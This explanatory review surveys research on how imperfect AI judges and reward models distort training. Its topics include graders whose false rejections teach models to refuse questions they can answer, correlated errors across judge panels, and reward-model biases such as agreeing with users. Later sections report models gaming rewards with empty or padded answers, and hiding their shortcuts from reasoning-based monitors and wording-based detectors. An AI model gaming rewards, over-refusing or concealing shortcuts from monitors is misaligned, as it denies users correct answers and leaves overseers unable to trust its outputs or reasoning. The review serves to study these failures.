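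Results with two other graders show that where the rejections fall matters more than how many there are. One grader rejected entire question types but no questions about capitals. Models trained with it refused about 70% of new questions but at most 2% of those about former capitals. The other grader made as many rejections as the Mistral judge but scattered them over the training questions. With that grader, Llama refused 95% of questions about former capitals and 60% of those about present-day ones. Scattered rejections can therefore lead a model to refuse as many questions about former capitals as a judge's rejections do, but they don't produce the same sharp difference between former and present-day capitals.

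Unlike memorised wrong answers, this kind of loss didn't require repetition. In a separate test on TriviaQA, models that saw 3,840 questions once learned a strict judge's rejections about as well as models that saw 750 questions five times.

### Going further than the judge

When a judge rejected only some of the correct answers in a category, the trained models often applied something close to a rule to the whole category. At the strict cut, the OLMo judge rejected 84% of Llama's correct former-state answers and 46% of its correct present-day ones. The model trained with that judge refused 89% in the first group and 5% in the second. Llama refused 62–95% of even the former capitals that its own judge would have accepted, depending on the judge, and Qwen refused 31–58%.

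One reason for this is the reward. Suppose a model can recognise a kind of question but can't tell which of its answers to those questions the judge will accept. If the judge accepts 16% of the answers, answering earns 0.16 on average and refusing earns 0.5, so the model does best to refuse every question of that kind. If the judge accepts 54%, the model does best to answer them all.

This can't be the whole explanation. At the lenient cut, the Qwen3.5 judge would have accepted 70% of Llama's correct answers about former capitals, yet the model refused 42%. An unlucky sample may be part of the reason, since the judge had rejected half of the 12 answers the model trained on. Yue and Vance also report that a rule based on expected reward failed to predict the differences between judges.

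### The answers underneath

The models could still name most of the capitals they had refused to give. When the researchers prevented them from writing "I don't know" or anything similar, models trained with the four strict judges gave the right capital for 95% of the questions Llama had refused and 90% of those Qwen had refused. Usually it was the same answer they had given before training.

The models did lose some knowledge. When forced to answer every new question, those trained with the strict Qwen3.5 judge were 1.8 points less accurate than the untrained models. The drift penalty also protected them. In two Llama runs that used a judge at the ordinary cut but no drift penalty, accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 75% to 39%. So a rejected kind may be easy to recover after light training like this, but the result doesn't guarantee the same after heavier training.

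### A jury, and a second lost category

A majority vote of all five judges told right answers from wrong ones better than any single judge did, but it did not solve the problem. When the judges' thresholds were set so that the vote accepted 35% of answers, it rejected 10 of Llama's 12 training answers and 11 of Qwen's. Llama refused 95% of the questions about former capitals, and Qwen refused 85%. On PopQA, when one judge rejected a right answer, at least two of the other three main judges also rejected it 76–88% of the time.

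A looser jury might do better. A jury that accepted as many wrong answers as a single judge at a middle cutoff would have rejected only four and two of the 12, but Yue and Vance did not train a model with that jury.

Capitals were not the only casualty. The judges had also rejected many right answers to questions of the form "In what country is X?" In the regular test set, Llama models from the strict judges refused about half of the five such questions. Five is too few to conclude anything, so the researchers ran the saved models on 2,569 fresh PopQA questions. These are the refusal rates on country questions that each untrained model had answered correctly in at least 31 of 32 samples:

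| Trained with | Llama, 85 questions | Qwen, 70 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Strict judges | 83% | 52% |
| Random rejections, same overall refusal rate | 42% | 27% |
| Answer key | 3% | 4% |

At the lenient cut, Llama's extra loss on country questions was only one point. On some kinds of question, the strict judges' models refused less than the control. Llama refused 56% of questions about a person's occupation, compared with 95% for the control, though there were only 17 such questions.

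A strict judge therefore seems mainly to move refusals from one kind of question to another. Across all three question sets, out of every 100 new questions, models trained with the strict judges refused 25.5 that they could have answered correctly, and the random controls refused 26.6. A developer who tracked only accuracy and the overall refusal rate would not have noticed this shift.

### When the answer key is wrong

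Answer keys also make false rejections. On NQ-open, the key compares replies with a few short reference strings, and it rejected 37–39% of the untrained models' right answers, compared with 4–13% on the other two sets. These errors were spread across different kinds of questions, and the models became less likely to answer questions of any kind. After training, Llama refused 70% of new questions, and its score fell from 61.1 to 59.8.

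Four of the six Qwen runs with this key collapsed into saying "I don't know" to every question. They had also lost knowledge, since they were right on only about 4% of new questions when forced to answer, compared with 26% for the untrained model.

A language model can write equally poor answer keys. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), a 14-billion-parameter model listed the acceptable answers for a task that asks for a word that fits a given definition. Its lists contained 51% of the valid words, and the lists for 2,157 of the 2,400 items omitted at least one.

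False rejections don't always do lasting harm. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models to add and subtract decimals with a grader that rejected correct answers written in a common format. The models changed their format and eventually did about as well as they did with an accurate grader. When the grader rejected every answer in English, a Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese.

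Those models could keep the correct answer and change how they presented it. A model whose judge rejects the claim that Rome was a capital can't do this, because the judge rejects every wording of the claim and rewards only "I don't know". Egashira and colleagues point out that if a grader rejects everything in one domain, the model gets no useful signal there. In Yue and Vance's experiment, the reward for refusing did provide a signal, but it favored refusing over answering correctly.

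### Letting the model grade itself

If a grader's knowledge adds so little, a developer might do without it. Yue and Vance used a method that needs no labels or judge. They sampled 32 answers to each training question from the untrained model. If at least 20 agreed, they used that answer as the key. Otherwise, they rewarded only "I don't know".

They tried it on all six combinations of model and question set, with three runs each. On average it scored 0.2 points below the answer key, with a 95% interval from 1.1 below to 0.7 above. None of the 18 runs collapsed. At this setting, Qwen refused 9% of the former capitals it had known, and Llama refused 11%. Better-informed graders still did better. Sonnet scored 2.0 points higher than the model's own vote, and the judge with the reference answer scored 3.1 points higher.

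For Qwen on TriviaQA, the vote scored 3.4 points below the answer key. Qwen was overconfident on these questions. The vote rewarded answers that 20 to 25 of its samples agreed on, but only 47% of those answers were right. The trained model refused only 12% of new questions and gave 28 wrong answers per 100. Requiring 27 matching samples instead of 20 fixed the problem, but finding the right number takes labelled questions. Even with 100 of them, estimates of that number for this case ranged from 15 to 31.

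Yue and Vance's results don't fully support their claim that a model's own vote has no blind spot to pass on because it doesn't treat kinds of question differently. When they required all 32 samples to agree, Llama refused 59% of the former-capital questions. The model was less confident about these capitals than about familiar ones, so a strict enough vote singled them out much as a judge did.

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, offer an explanation of why majority votes work as well as they do. On math problems, they measured how well the update from a model's majority answers aligned with the update from the true answers. The two updates pointed in almost exactly the same direction, because wrong majorities on different problems had little in common and their effects largely cancelled out. Flipping 20% of the true verdicts at random also left the direction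 unchanged. Flipping the same share according to response length cut the alignment from about 1 to 0.29, which fits the finding that errors spread when they follow a recognisable pattern.

Even so, training with the answer key eventually worked better in Wilson and colleagues' runs. The model's accuracy on MATH-500, measured by majority vote over 64 samples, rose from 74.7% to 77.2% when it trained with its own vote and to 84.5% when it trained with the key. The near-tie on short factual questions may not hold where training can teach the model more.

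It also matters that Yue and Vance took their votes from the untrained model and never updated them. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), a model learned from its own majority answer, which changed as it trained. On a hard set of math problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, as the model learned to give nearly the same answer to every problem. Training stayed stable when the labels came from the untrained model instead. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a small model whose majority answers were nearly all wrong from the start. As it trained, its answers grew steadily more consistent while its accuracy fell to zero. Frozen votes also have a drawback: Wilson and colleagues found that they reproduced far less of the correct update than fresh votes did.

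Another way to avoid a strict judge is to leave the cut at 0.5 and raise the reward for "I don't know". Yue and Vance raised it to 0.85 and left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which would have cancelled much of the change. The former capitals survived about as well as with the answer key. But the judge still rewarded wrong answers, and with the Qwen3.5 judge, the Qwen model gave twice as many wrong answers as with the key.

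### How far the results reach

The clearest losses all come from PopQA, with short factual answers and models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. In 446 further runs with three smaller models, judges' rejections also spread to new questions, but more weakly. Most combinations of model, grader and cut had two to six runs. The researchers wrote the capitals test after noticing the judges' doubts in the training data, but they fixed its questions and answers before running any model on it.

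Yue and Vance also looked for the effect in a very different task, deciding whether to help with a request. Two untrained models responded to 1,200 harmless and 500 harmful requests in ten categories, and two judges scored the responses. The judges' rejections of harmless answers did not cluster in any category, so there was no blind spot to pass on, and they trained no models. It is still unknown whether a judge with a blind spot would cause a similar loss in open-ended writing.

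The losses also depend on the reward for "I don't know". Without that reward, a judge that rejected every answer about former states would have given no training signal on those questions.

The judge scored whole replies, so the runs show how wrongful penalties spread but do not test token masks. Masking the same 12 answers would probably have done much less harm, since the model already knew those capitals, but Yue and Vance did not run that comparison.

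## Where blind spots come from and why a second judge may share them

Judges from four developers all rejected correct answers about former states. Yue and Vance did not trace this shared error to a source, but other researchers have traced selectors' errors to their pretraining, the preference data, the people who label it and the instructions a judge receives. If many models share a source of error, a second judge will probably make the same mistake as the first.

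### What a reward model keeps from its base model

A reward model usually starts as an ordinary language model. The developer changes it to output a single score instead of the next word, then trains it on preference data, which consists of pairs of answers like those used in DPO. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested how far the original model's leanings survive this training.

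They asked questions that call for a one-word answer, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", and had the reward model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer. Then they checked where two sets of words that psychologists had compiled ranked. One set concerns *agency*, the pursuit of individual goals ("success", "skills"), and the other concerns *communion*, relationships with other people ("love", "friends").

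The test covered ten leading reward models, all built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma, and 54 versions of the question. The Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than the Gemma-based models did. When the question asked for the worst thing, the pattern reversed. The ten top-scoring tokens included, on average, five communion words and no agency words for the Gemma-based models, compared with 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for the Llama-based models. Before fine-tuning, the underlying language models already differed in the same way in the probabilities they gave these words.

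To see whether preference data could remove the gap, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma, varying only the source and amount of data. With 77,000 pairs, the gap narrowed for about the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. The source of the data made little difference, but the amount mattered, and it took roughly 100,000 pairs to mitigate the gap. Reward models built on Qwen still differed from both the Llama and Gemma models after 100,000 pairs. Two published reward models kept a large gap after more than 630,000 pairs, perhaps because their training method deliberately preserves the base model's ability to write text.

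Preferring "freedom" to "love" isn't an error, and reward models rarely score one-word answers. Christian and colleagues didn't train a language model on these rewards, so the effect on a trained model is unknown. But if it takes 100,000 pairs to shift a broad leaning, a few dozen pairs about a rare subject probably won't correct the base model's errors on that subject. A judge that a developer only prompts gets no such correction.

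### Biases from the preference data

Preference data can also introduce errors, much as the skewed step labels in PRM800K led process reward models to approve too much. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, four recent and one older, for several known biases and tried a simple fix.

| Bias | Finding | Effect of the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Length | All five affected, in different directions | Reduced |
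| Hedging | Accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure" | Reduced |
| Position in a list of options | All five affected | Reduced in three models |
| Agreement with a user's wrong suggestion | 24–63% of the time, on questions the model otherwise got right | No improvement without side effects |
| Familiar writing style | Weak on average, stronger for some styles | Classed as resistant |

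The length results show how correcting a bias can cause new errors. The older model favoured long answers. Developers of newer models curated their data to remove that bias, and several of these models now penalise long answers, sometimes ranking a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

Fein and colleagues measured the preference for familiar styles using 4,800 responses written by 24 language models. They calculated how predictable each response was to one model, such as a Qwen, compared with a panel of others. A response that is unusually predictable to Qwen presumably has a style close to Qwen's. This measure's correlation with the reward averaged only about 0.1, but every reward model had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative, with some individual models' styles. Some of this could reflect quality, since a strong model's answers may be both typical of that model and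 better. Still, a model trained on such a reward could raise its score by imitating a particular style.

The fix relies on the list of numbers with which the reward model represents an answer. Fein and colleagues average these lists over verbose answers and subtract the average over concise ones, which gives a direction that corresponds to length. They then remove that direction from every answer before the model scores it:

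new representation = h − (p · h) × p

Here h is the original representation, p is the direction scaled to length 1, and p · h measures how far h extends along p. In the older model, this cut the correlation between length and reward from 0.61 to 0.07. Across the five models, average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a standard test, fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%.

The same approach failed for agreement with users, because reducing agreement with wrong suggestions also reduced agreement with right ones or had other drawbacks. Fein and colleagues argue that the preference for familiar styles is similarly hard to separate from content. The biases that remain are therefore those that most closely resemble good judgement.

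In their figures, the agreement bias seems to depend more on preference training than on the base model. Two reward models built on the same Llama by different developers agreed with a user's wrong suggestion 31% and 58% of the time. A third model, with the same developer and training method as the first but built on a Qwen of similar size, did so 24% of the time. This comparison rests on only three models, each tested on the questions it could answer.

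### When the raters' judgement shifts

People label much of the preference data, and their judgement may change with their working conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, argue that sustained stress or distressing material could shift what raters prefer, and expect the shift to favour answers that validate the user's feelings early and strongly.

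Suppose rested raters prefer a validating answer to a more measured one 45% of the time, and strained raters do so 65% of the time. If 10% of the raters are strained, the validating answer wins 47% of comparisons. If 60% are strained, it wins 57%, and the reward model learns to prefer it. Collecting a million more labels only makes the estimate of 57% more precise. The raters don't have to influence one another for this to happen, as long as strain shifts most of their preferences in the same direction.

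This is still a hypothesis. The paper contains five predictions and a plan for a pilot study, but no measurements of raters. Most of the public evidence of strain comes from people who moderate content or label harmful material. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that the same workers may also rank ordinary answers, but there is little direct evidence of how strain affects those rankings.

### Rules that get lost in a long list

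A judge can also miss a violation because of how the developer asks about it. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) tested six judges on 500 conversations and 57 rules, simplified from OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. Each judge checked every rule in a separate call, and also checked all 57 together.

In one conversation from Liao et al., a parent asks whether melatonin is safe for a 10-year-old, and the AI replies that it generally is and suggests trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged this reply as a violation when given only the rule against regulated advice, but found no violation when given all 57 rules. In another conversation, a passenger who feels "a bit buzzed" asks whether to take over from a drunker driver, and the AI says yes. A different judge classified this reply as encouraging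 illegal behaviour when given only that rule, but as safe behaviour when given the whole list.

Each judge gave significantly different verdicts in the two settings on 65% to 79% of the rules, and nearly all of the shifts were towards leniency. The judges' overall verdicts almost always matched the rule-by-rule verdicts they gave in the same response, so the leniency arose when they assessed the individual rules, not when they combined the results.

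The judges' overall verdicts conflicted with their separate checks in roughly 10–30% of conversations with two rules and 40–80% with all 57. Some of this increase would occur even if a long list didn't affect the judge, because a single violation counts against the whole list. If each separate check had a 1% chance of a false alarm, 57 independent checks would produce at least one 44% of the time. The shifts on individual rules are better evidence that a long list affects the judge, but they don't show which verdict was right. Many of the largest shifts were on rules such as "Be warm", where a separate check may be too strict. A developer who uses the long list therefore risks more false acceptances, while one who checks each rule separately may get more false rejections and needs 57 calls per answer.

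Liao and colleagues tried three remedies:

- *Prompting.* Requiring a verdict on every rule before the overall one made three judges more consistent and two less.
- *Training.* They trained a Gemma judge to match its own separate verdicts, which cut its rate of inconsistency from 71% to 38%.
- *Rewriting the rules.* Two revised lists, which state explicitly which rules take priority, resolved the conflict in 18% and 21% of conversations and created one in 4%.

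They didn't test whether a more consistent judge produces a better trained model.

### Five judges and one kind of question

A common precaution is to use several judges and take a majority vote. Suppose each of five judges wrongly rejects 30% of the good answers to one kind of question. The majority rejects a good answer if at least three judges do. If their errors are independent, the chance of this is

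10 × 0.3³ × 0.7² + 5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7 + 0.3⁵ = 0.163

The vote then cuts wrongful rejections from 30% to 16%. If all five judges reject the same answers, the rate stays at 30%.

Real judges fall somewhere in between. In a simple model, all five judges give the same verdict with probability c and otherwise decide independently, so the correlation between any two judges' errors is c.

| Correlation of errors | Majority wrongly rejects | All five wrongly reject |
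|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 0.2% |
| 0.21 | 19% | 6.5% |
| 0.56 | 24% | 17% |
| 1 | 30% | 30% |

Correlation has a much larger effect on unanimous errors. Even at a correlation of 0.21, all five judges are wrong together about 27 times as often as independent judges would be, so unanimity is much weaker evidence than it appears.

A majority vote also increases errors when most of the judges are usually wrong. If each judge rejects 70% of the good answers of some kind, and the judges err independently, the majority rejects 84% of them. A jury will usually reject good answers of a kind that most of its members reject, as the failed jury in Yue and Vance's study illustrates.

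### How much judges' errors overlap

The two middle correlations in the table come from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026). It found an average correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, made from five open models with two prompts each, and 0.56 among GPT, Claude and Grok judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine judges from seven model families on judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. *SynthAVE* (2026) measured a panel of 21 judge configurations for online-shopping data.

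All three papers convert the average correlation into a number of *effective votes*:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × average correlation)

With an average correlation of 0.39 between judges, any number of them can provide at most about 2.6 effective votes.

| Panel | Judges | Average correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, seven families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues, open models | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
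| Hossain and colleagues, GPT, Claude and Grok | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues, six frontier and five open models | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |

This number measures how much independent evidence a panel provides, not how accurate it is. The *SynthAVE* panel beat every one of its members despite having only 2.6 effective votes. Kohli's panel scored 72.0% on one dataset, against 71.8% for the best single judge, and lost to the best judge by 6.5 and 2.5 points on two others.

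All nine of Kohli's judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. In about half of these cases, the judges saw a contradiction where there was none. Some of the errors are debatable, though, because the correct label was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, and Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed.

Choosing judges from different companies may not help much. The GPT, Claude and Grok judges were each right more than 90% of the time, but they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as chance would predict. Frontier models from different companies had about as many errors in common as Gemini models had with one another. The correlation between the errors of frontier models and those of weaker open models was only 0.07, but the weaker models also made more errors. Adding five open models to a panel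 of six frontier models raised its accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%, but GPT, Claude and Grok alone reached 93.3%. On a second dataset, about safety, the mixed panel did best.

An average correlation can also hide a blind spot. Hossain and colleagues found that when a few judges in a panel share a weakness, the measured correlation can fall even as the majority vote gets less reliable.

### Stronger models make more similar mistakes

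The overlap may grow as models improve. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compared 130 models on two sets of multiple-choice questions. Two accurate models agree often just because both are usually right, so the researchers corrected for that:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For example, if two models each get 80% of four-option questions right and err independently, they agree about 65.3% of the time. If they actually agree 80% of the time, their similarity is (0.800 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or 0.42. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives to every option.

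Goel and colleagues sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, and harder questions explained little of this trend. The models date from 2024 or earlier, but the high correlation Hossain and colleagues found among more recent frontier judges fits the trend.

Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark other models' written answers without a reference answer. Every judge gave higher marks to models that made mistakes like its own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked a smaller Qwen as 71% correct and a larger Llama as 67%, although the Llama had scored higher on the multiple-choice versions of the questions, 51% to 41%. These are correlations, so they don't prove that similarity causes the higher marks. But a judge that shares a misconception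 with the trained model would naturally accept answers based on it.

Training a judge in a particular character may matter less. *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* (Garg, 2026) found that such training changed the scores judges gave to identical stories, but that judges only slightly favoured stories from their own character or model family.

Goel and colleagues also trained larger models on labels from smaller ones. The larger model gained more on tasks where the two had made different mistakes beforehand. This suggests that a model can learn more from a selector that differs from it, even if the selector is weaker overall.

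### Filtering out disagreement

Developers can also use a second judge to find doubtful verdicts. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions, using judges that scored each answer against a list of criteria. They tried averaging two judges' scores, and they also tried a filter for answers on which the judges strongly disagreed. The filter gives such an answer the average reward of the others in its group, so the answer's advantage is zero.

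These are the results on HealthBench:

| Judges | Score |
|---|---|
| Gemini alone | 0.296 |
| DeepSeek alone | 0.338 |
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 0.339 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, averaged | 0.307 |
| The same, with the filter | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted by confidence | 0.330 |
| The same, with the filter | 0.364 |

Averaging alone did no better than the best single judge. With the filter, which removed about 5% of answers for the first pair, both pairs beat the best single judge. The size of the benefit is uncertain. In a smaller test with the first pair, the score was 0.314 without a filter, 0.330 with the chosen threshold, and 0.301 and 0.273 with the thresholds on either side of it. These swings suggest that luck plays a large part. On science questions, the best pair scored 0.412 and the best single judge 0.406, not a significant difference.

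Liu and colleagues warn that their method reduces the biases of individual judges but not those the judges share. They didn't measure either effect, but the arithmetic supports the warning. Suppose two judges each wrongly reject 30% of the good answers of one kind. If their errors are independent, they disagree on 42% of those answers and both reject 9%. After the filter removes the answers they disagree on, 16% of the remaining answers are wrongly rejected. If the judges make exactly the same errors, they never disagree, so the filter removes nothing and the rate stays at 30%.

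When only one judge has the blind spot, the filter discards the good answers that judge wrongly rejects, which usually does less harm than penalising the model for them. But if that judge rejects every good answer of a certain kind, the filter may remove them all, and the model never learns from the rewards to give such answers. The filter also discards bad answers that only one judge correctly rejects. If one judge detects that a medical answer recommends a dangerous dose and the other approves it, the answer goes unpenalised.

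## How behaviour shifts to what the selector does not check

When a judge wrongly rejects answers about former states, the harm falls mostly on questions of that kind, and the training data contain a limited number of them. The harm from wrongly accepting answers can grow, because in reinforcement learning the model writes the answers it learns from. If the judge accepts some type of bad answer, training makes the model produce it more often, which earns it more reward and reinforces it further. Researchers call this *reward hacking*.

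Suppose a model's honest attempts at a set of hard problems are right 40% of the time and never improve. The judge accepts all the correct attempts and rejects the rest. At first, one output in a thousand is an empty answer, which is always wrong but passes 90% of the time. In each round, the developer keeps the accepted outputs and trains the model to produce honest and empty answers in the same proportions as in that set. The odds of an empty answer rise by a factor of 0.9/0.4, or 2.25, per round.

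| Round | Empty answers | Accepted by the judge | Actually right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 40% | 40% |
| 5 | 5% | 43% | 38% |
| 10 | 77% | 78% | 9% |
| 15 | 99% | 90% | 0.2% |

The starting share of empty answers makes little difference. If only one output in a million were empty, the same takeover would happen about nine rounds later. Empty answers take over because they earn more than honest attempts. If honest attempts passed 95% of the time, the empty answers would slowly disappear.

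### Which false acceptances spread

*Single-Database Rewards Are Hackable* (2026) describes a case where the shortcut disappeared in models that write database queries. In a pilot experiment, every database contained a planted table with saved answers to half of the questions. A lenient reward accepted answers read from this table. A strict reward also ran each query on altered copies of the database, where the saved answers were out of date.

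The model had learned the shortcut from examples planted in its fine-tuning data, and it used the table in 16.9% of test samples. Training with the lenient reward cut this to 2.1%, close to the 1.5% with the strict one. Queries that read the table earned an average reward of 0.65, while other queries earned 0.88, so training favoured the other queries. Accuracy rose from 8.1% to 15.4% with the lenient reward and to 12.9% with the strict one. Each result comes from one run of 60 steps, and according to the paper, training could still favour a shortcut on questions the model can't solve.

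A shortcut must also turn up before training can reinforce it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) combines the two requirements in an exposure score for judges of math answers:

exposure = share of the model's responses of a given type × share of those the judge accepts

With 256 responses per update, a type of response that makes up 0.1% of the total and passes the judge 60% of the time earns a reward about once every 6.5 updates. If it passes 2% of the time, it earns one about every 195 updates. How often a type appears depends on the model, so a judge that works well with one model may fail with another. The acceptance rate for a specific wording also differed from its type's average by up to 67 percentage points, so a judge can look fairly safe on average and still accept the wording the model uses.

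### Training against step judges

Process reward models score each step of a solution, and a model trained on those scores can learn to raise them without solving more problems. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model on problems from AIME, a difficult American school competition, with a process reward model's score as the only reward. When Skywork was the judge, the score climbed from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 3–4%. With a Qwen judge, the score reached a perfect 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero.

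The two failures looked very different. The Skywork judge estimates how likely a solution is to succeed, and the model trained with it wrote elaborate, flawed reasoning. The Qwen judge checks for wrong steps and gives a solution the score of its worst step. The model trained with it wrote one introductory sentence and no mathematics, so its output contained no wrong steps.

Tiwari and colleagues reworded the trained model's solutions without changing the mathematics, to see what the Skywork judge was rewarding. On new problems, the average score fell from 0.641 to 0.472, compared with 0.246 for the untrained model. They attribute the lost 43% of the gain to style. The other 57% survived rewording but does not necessarily reflect good reasoning.

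Tests before training gave little warning of this. When the researchers reworded ordinary solutions, the score from a larger Skywork judge changed by only 0.02 on average. The Qwen judge also resisted a direct search for text that would raise its scores on flawed solutions, yet it was the judge that ordinary training defeated completely.

But the model could solve almost none of the problems in this test, so honest attempts had little chance of outscoring a shortcut. The results don't show that the same collapse would occur on problems the model often gets right.

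Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, used easier problems and trained two judges from the same language model on the same solutions, changing only the labels. One judge learned from human labels marking the first wrong step. The other learned without human labels, from the probabilities a language model gave to "correct" and "incorrect" after each step.

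The two were almost equally good at picking the best of eight answers, averaging 60.0% and 60.1% over three benchmarks. As rewards, with no check of the final answer, they behaved very differently:

| Trained model | Judge with human labels | Judge without human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Empty or meaningless replies from about step 30 | One-step replies from about step 100 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Collapsed within 50 steps | No collapse in 532 steps |
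| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Collapsed after several hundred steps | No collapse in 532 steps |

The runs without a collapse are good evidence that reward hacking isn't inevitable. Gadetsky and colleagues repeated each combination three times, and the trained models did well on independent benchmarks. The 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 47.3% after training with the label-free judge alone and 43.2% after training with a check of the final answer. The researchers have not fully explained why this judge held up better.

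Across the two studies, all three judges that look for wrong steps led at least one model to produce text with very little content, while the judge that estimates success led to elaborate reasoning. A judge trained to find errors would plausibly give high scores to text that contains nothing that could be wrong. But four judges are too few to establish a rule, and the difference between Gadetsky and colleagues' judges shows that where the labels come from matters, as well as what they mark.

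Checking some final answers didn't reliably fix the problem. Gadetsky and colleagues also added a correctness reward on 10% of the problems in some runs, but with the human-labelled judge, Qwen2.5-Math-7B still collapsed too quickly for them to evaluate it.

### Penalties that remove the signs

A penalty for bad behaviour can fail similarly if it responds to a sign of the behaviour instead of the behaviour itself. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to catch shortcuts, such as code that passes the tests without solving the problem. Training that acts directly on this reasoning can make it less useful for catching shortcuts.

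Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) estimates this effect from an existing training run, in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The run was small and not part of any production model. Over the course of training:

- terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent
- features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more frequent
- the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

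The last figure is a share, so it doesn't show whether the total number of shortcuts rose or fell. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them silently. If the 61% drop in terms meant 61% fewer openly discussed shortcuts, about 35 of the original 89 would remain, and the total would have fallen to 54. If the total instead rose by 26%, as the features of the solutions did, there would be 126 shortcuts, 80 of them openly discussed.

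The second reading is more plausible because it relies on features of the solutions, not on how the model described them. But those features are only signs of a shortcut, so the 26% is not a direct count of shortcuts. Silent shortcuts increased on both readings, from 11 to about 20 on one and about 46 on the other.

In a comparable run in which Google hid the reasoning from the training signal, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that training on the reasoning caused the model to stop mentioning hacking, but not that it caused the model to take more shortcuts, which might have increased anyway.

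*hacktrace* (2026) shows a similar evasion in code, using a setup in which ordinary reinforcement learning teaches models to cheat on programming tests. One penalty came from a detector that looked only at wording. At first, the detector scored a cheating solution above an honest one 96% of the time. By step 240 this had fallen to 14%, and 339 of 344 cheating solutions scored below 0.5. The cheating code now had few comments and made up 46% of the training solutions that passed.

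A second detector, which reads the model's internal activity instead of its wording, still flagged 96% of those shortcuts. It had played no part in that run. When the researchers based the penalty on this kind of detector, on a larger model, cheating made up 4.0% of passing solutions, compared with 95.9% without a penalty. So a penalty can work if the model can't easily change what the detector measures. However, that run lasted 120 steps, and the wording detector failed in a run twice as long.

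### Copying in retrieval systems

Retrieval systems ask a model to answer from passages found by a search. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) examines a common reward for this task, the share of the answer's sentences that a checker finds supported by the passages. A copied sentence is always easy to support, so the model can raise its score by copying instead of writing an answer.

Two attempted fixes for copying caused other problems. A penalty for drifting from the original model held copying at its original level, but refusals more than doubled and the answers became shorter and emptier. A penalty on copying led the model to decline most questions. Empty sentences and refusals also avoid unsupported claims, so the reward did not discourage them.

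Every standard method in the comparison raised the reward, but two language models that compared whole answers did not prefer any method's answers to the original model's. The paper's own method gives credit only for supported sentences that the model wrote itself. It mainly avoided damage, since its answers were better than those from the other methods but only about as good as the original model's.

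### When gaming does little harm

A model can exploit a selector without getting much worse at the task, as in Zhang's programming experiment with faulty tests. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) measures such exploitation more directly because its task, explaining which features led to a decision, has an exact checker. The study trained models with deliberately weakened versions of that checker.

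One of the four types of weakness did no harm. Another weakened checker accepted explanations whose cited features were enough to determine the decision, and the model learned to pad the list. In one explanation it cited eight features when only three mattered. The weakened checker's score reached 0.940 on 96 new cases, while the true reward fell about 9%, from 0.731 to 0.667. Most of the final gap of 0.273 between the score and the true reward was already there or came from the inflated score. The explanations didn't become unusually long, so a developer who monitored only length would have missed the change.

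These results suggest that not every exploited error ruins a model, but such errors still matter, since accuracy fell to zero with Tiwari and colleagues' Qwen judge. The harm seems to depend on whether the shortcut replaces the work, as an empty solution does, or only adds to it, as a padded list does.

### How much a limit on drift helps

Many developers add a penalty for drifting from the original model. A standard result, on which DPO also relies, gives the best trade-off between the reward and this penalty:

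final odds of a type of answer = original odds × e^(reward advantage / β)

Here β is the strength of the penalty, and the reward advantage is how much more that type earns than the alternative. For the empty answers in the first example, with an original share of 0.1% and an advantage of 0.5, the formula gives:

| Strength β | Final share of empty answers |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3% |
| 0.1 | 13% |
| 0.05 | 96% |
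| 0.001 | Almost 100% |

A strong penalty can therefore stop a rare shortcut from taking over, but a weak one can only delay it. Either penalty also holds back a rare but correct method just as much if that method has the same reward advantage.

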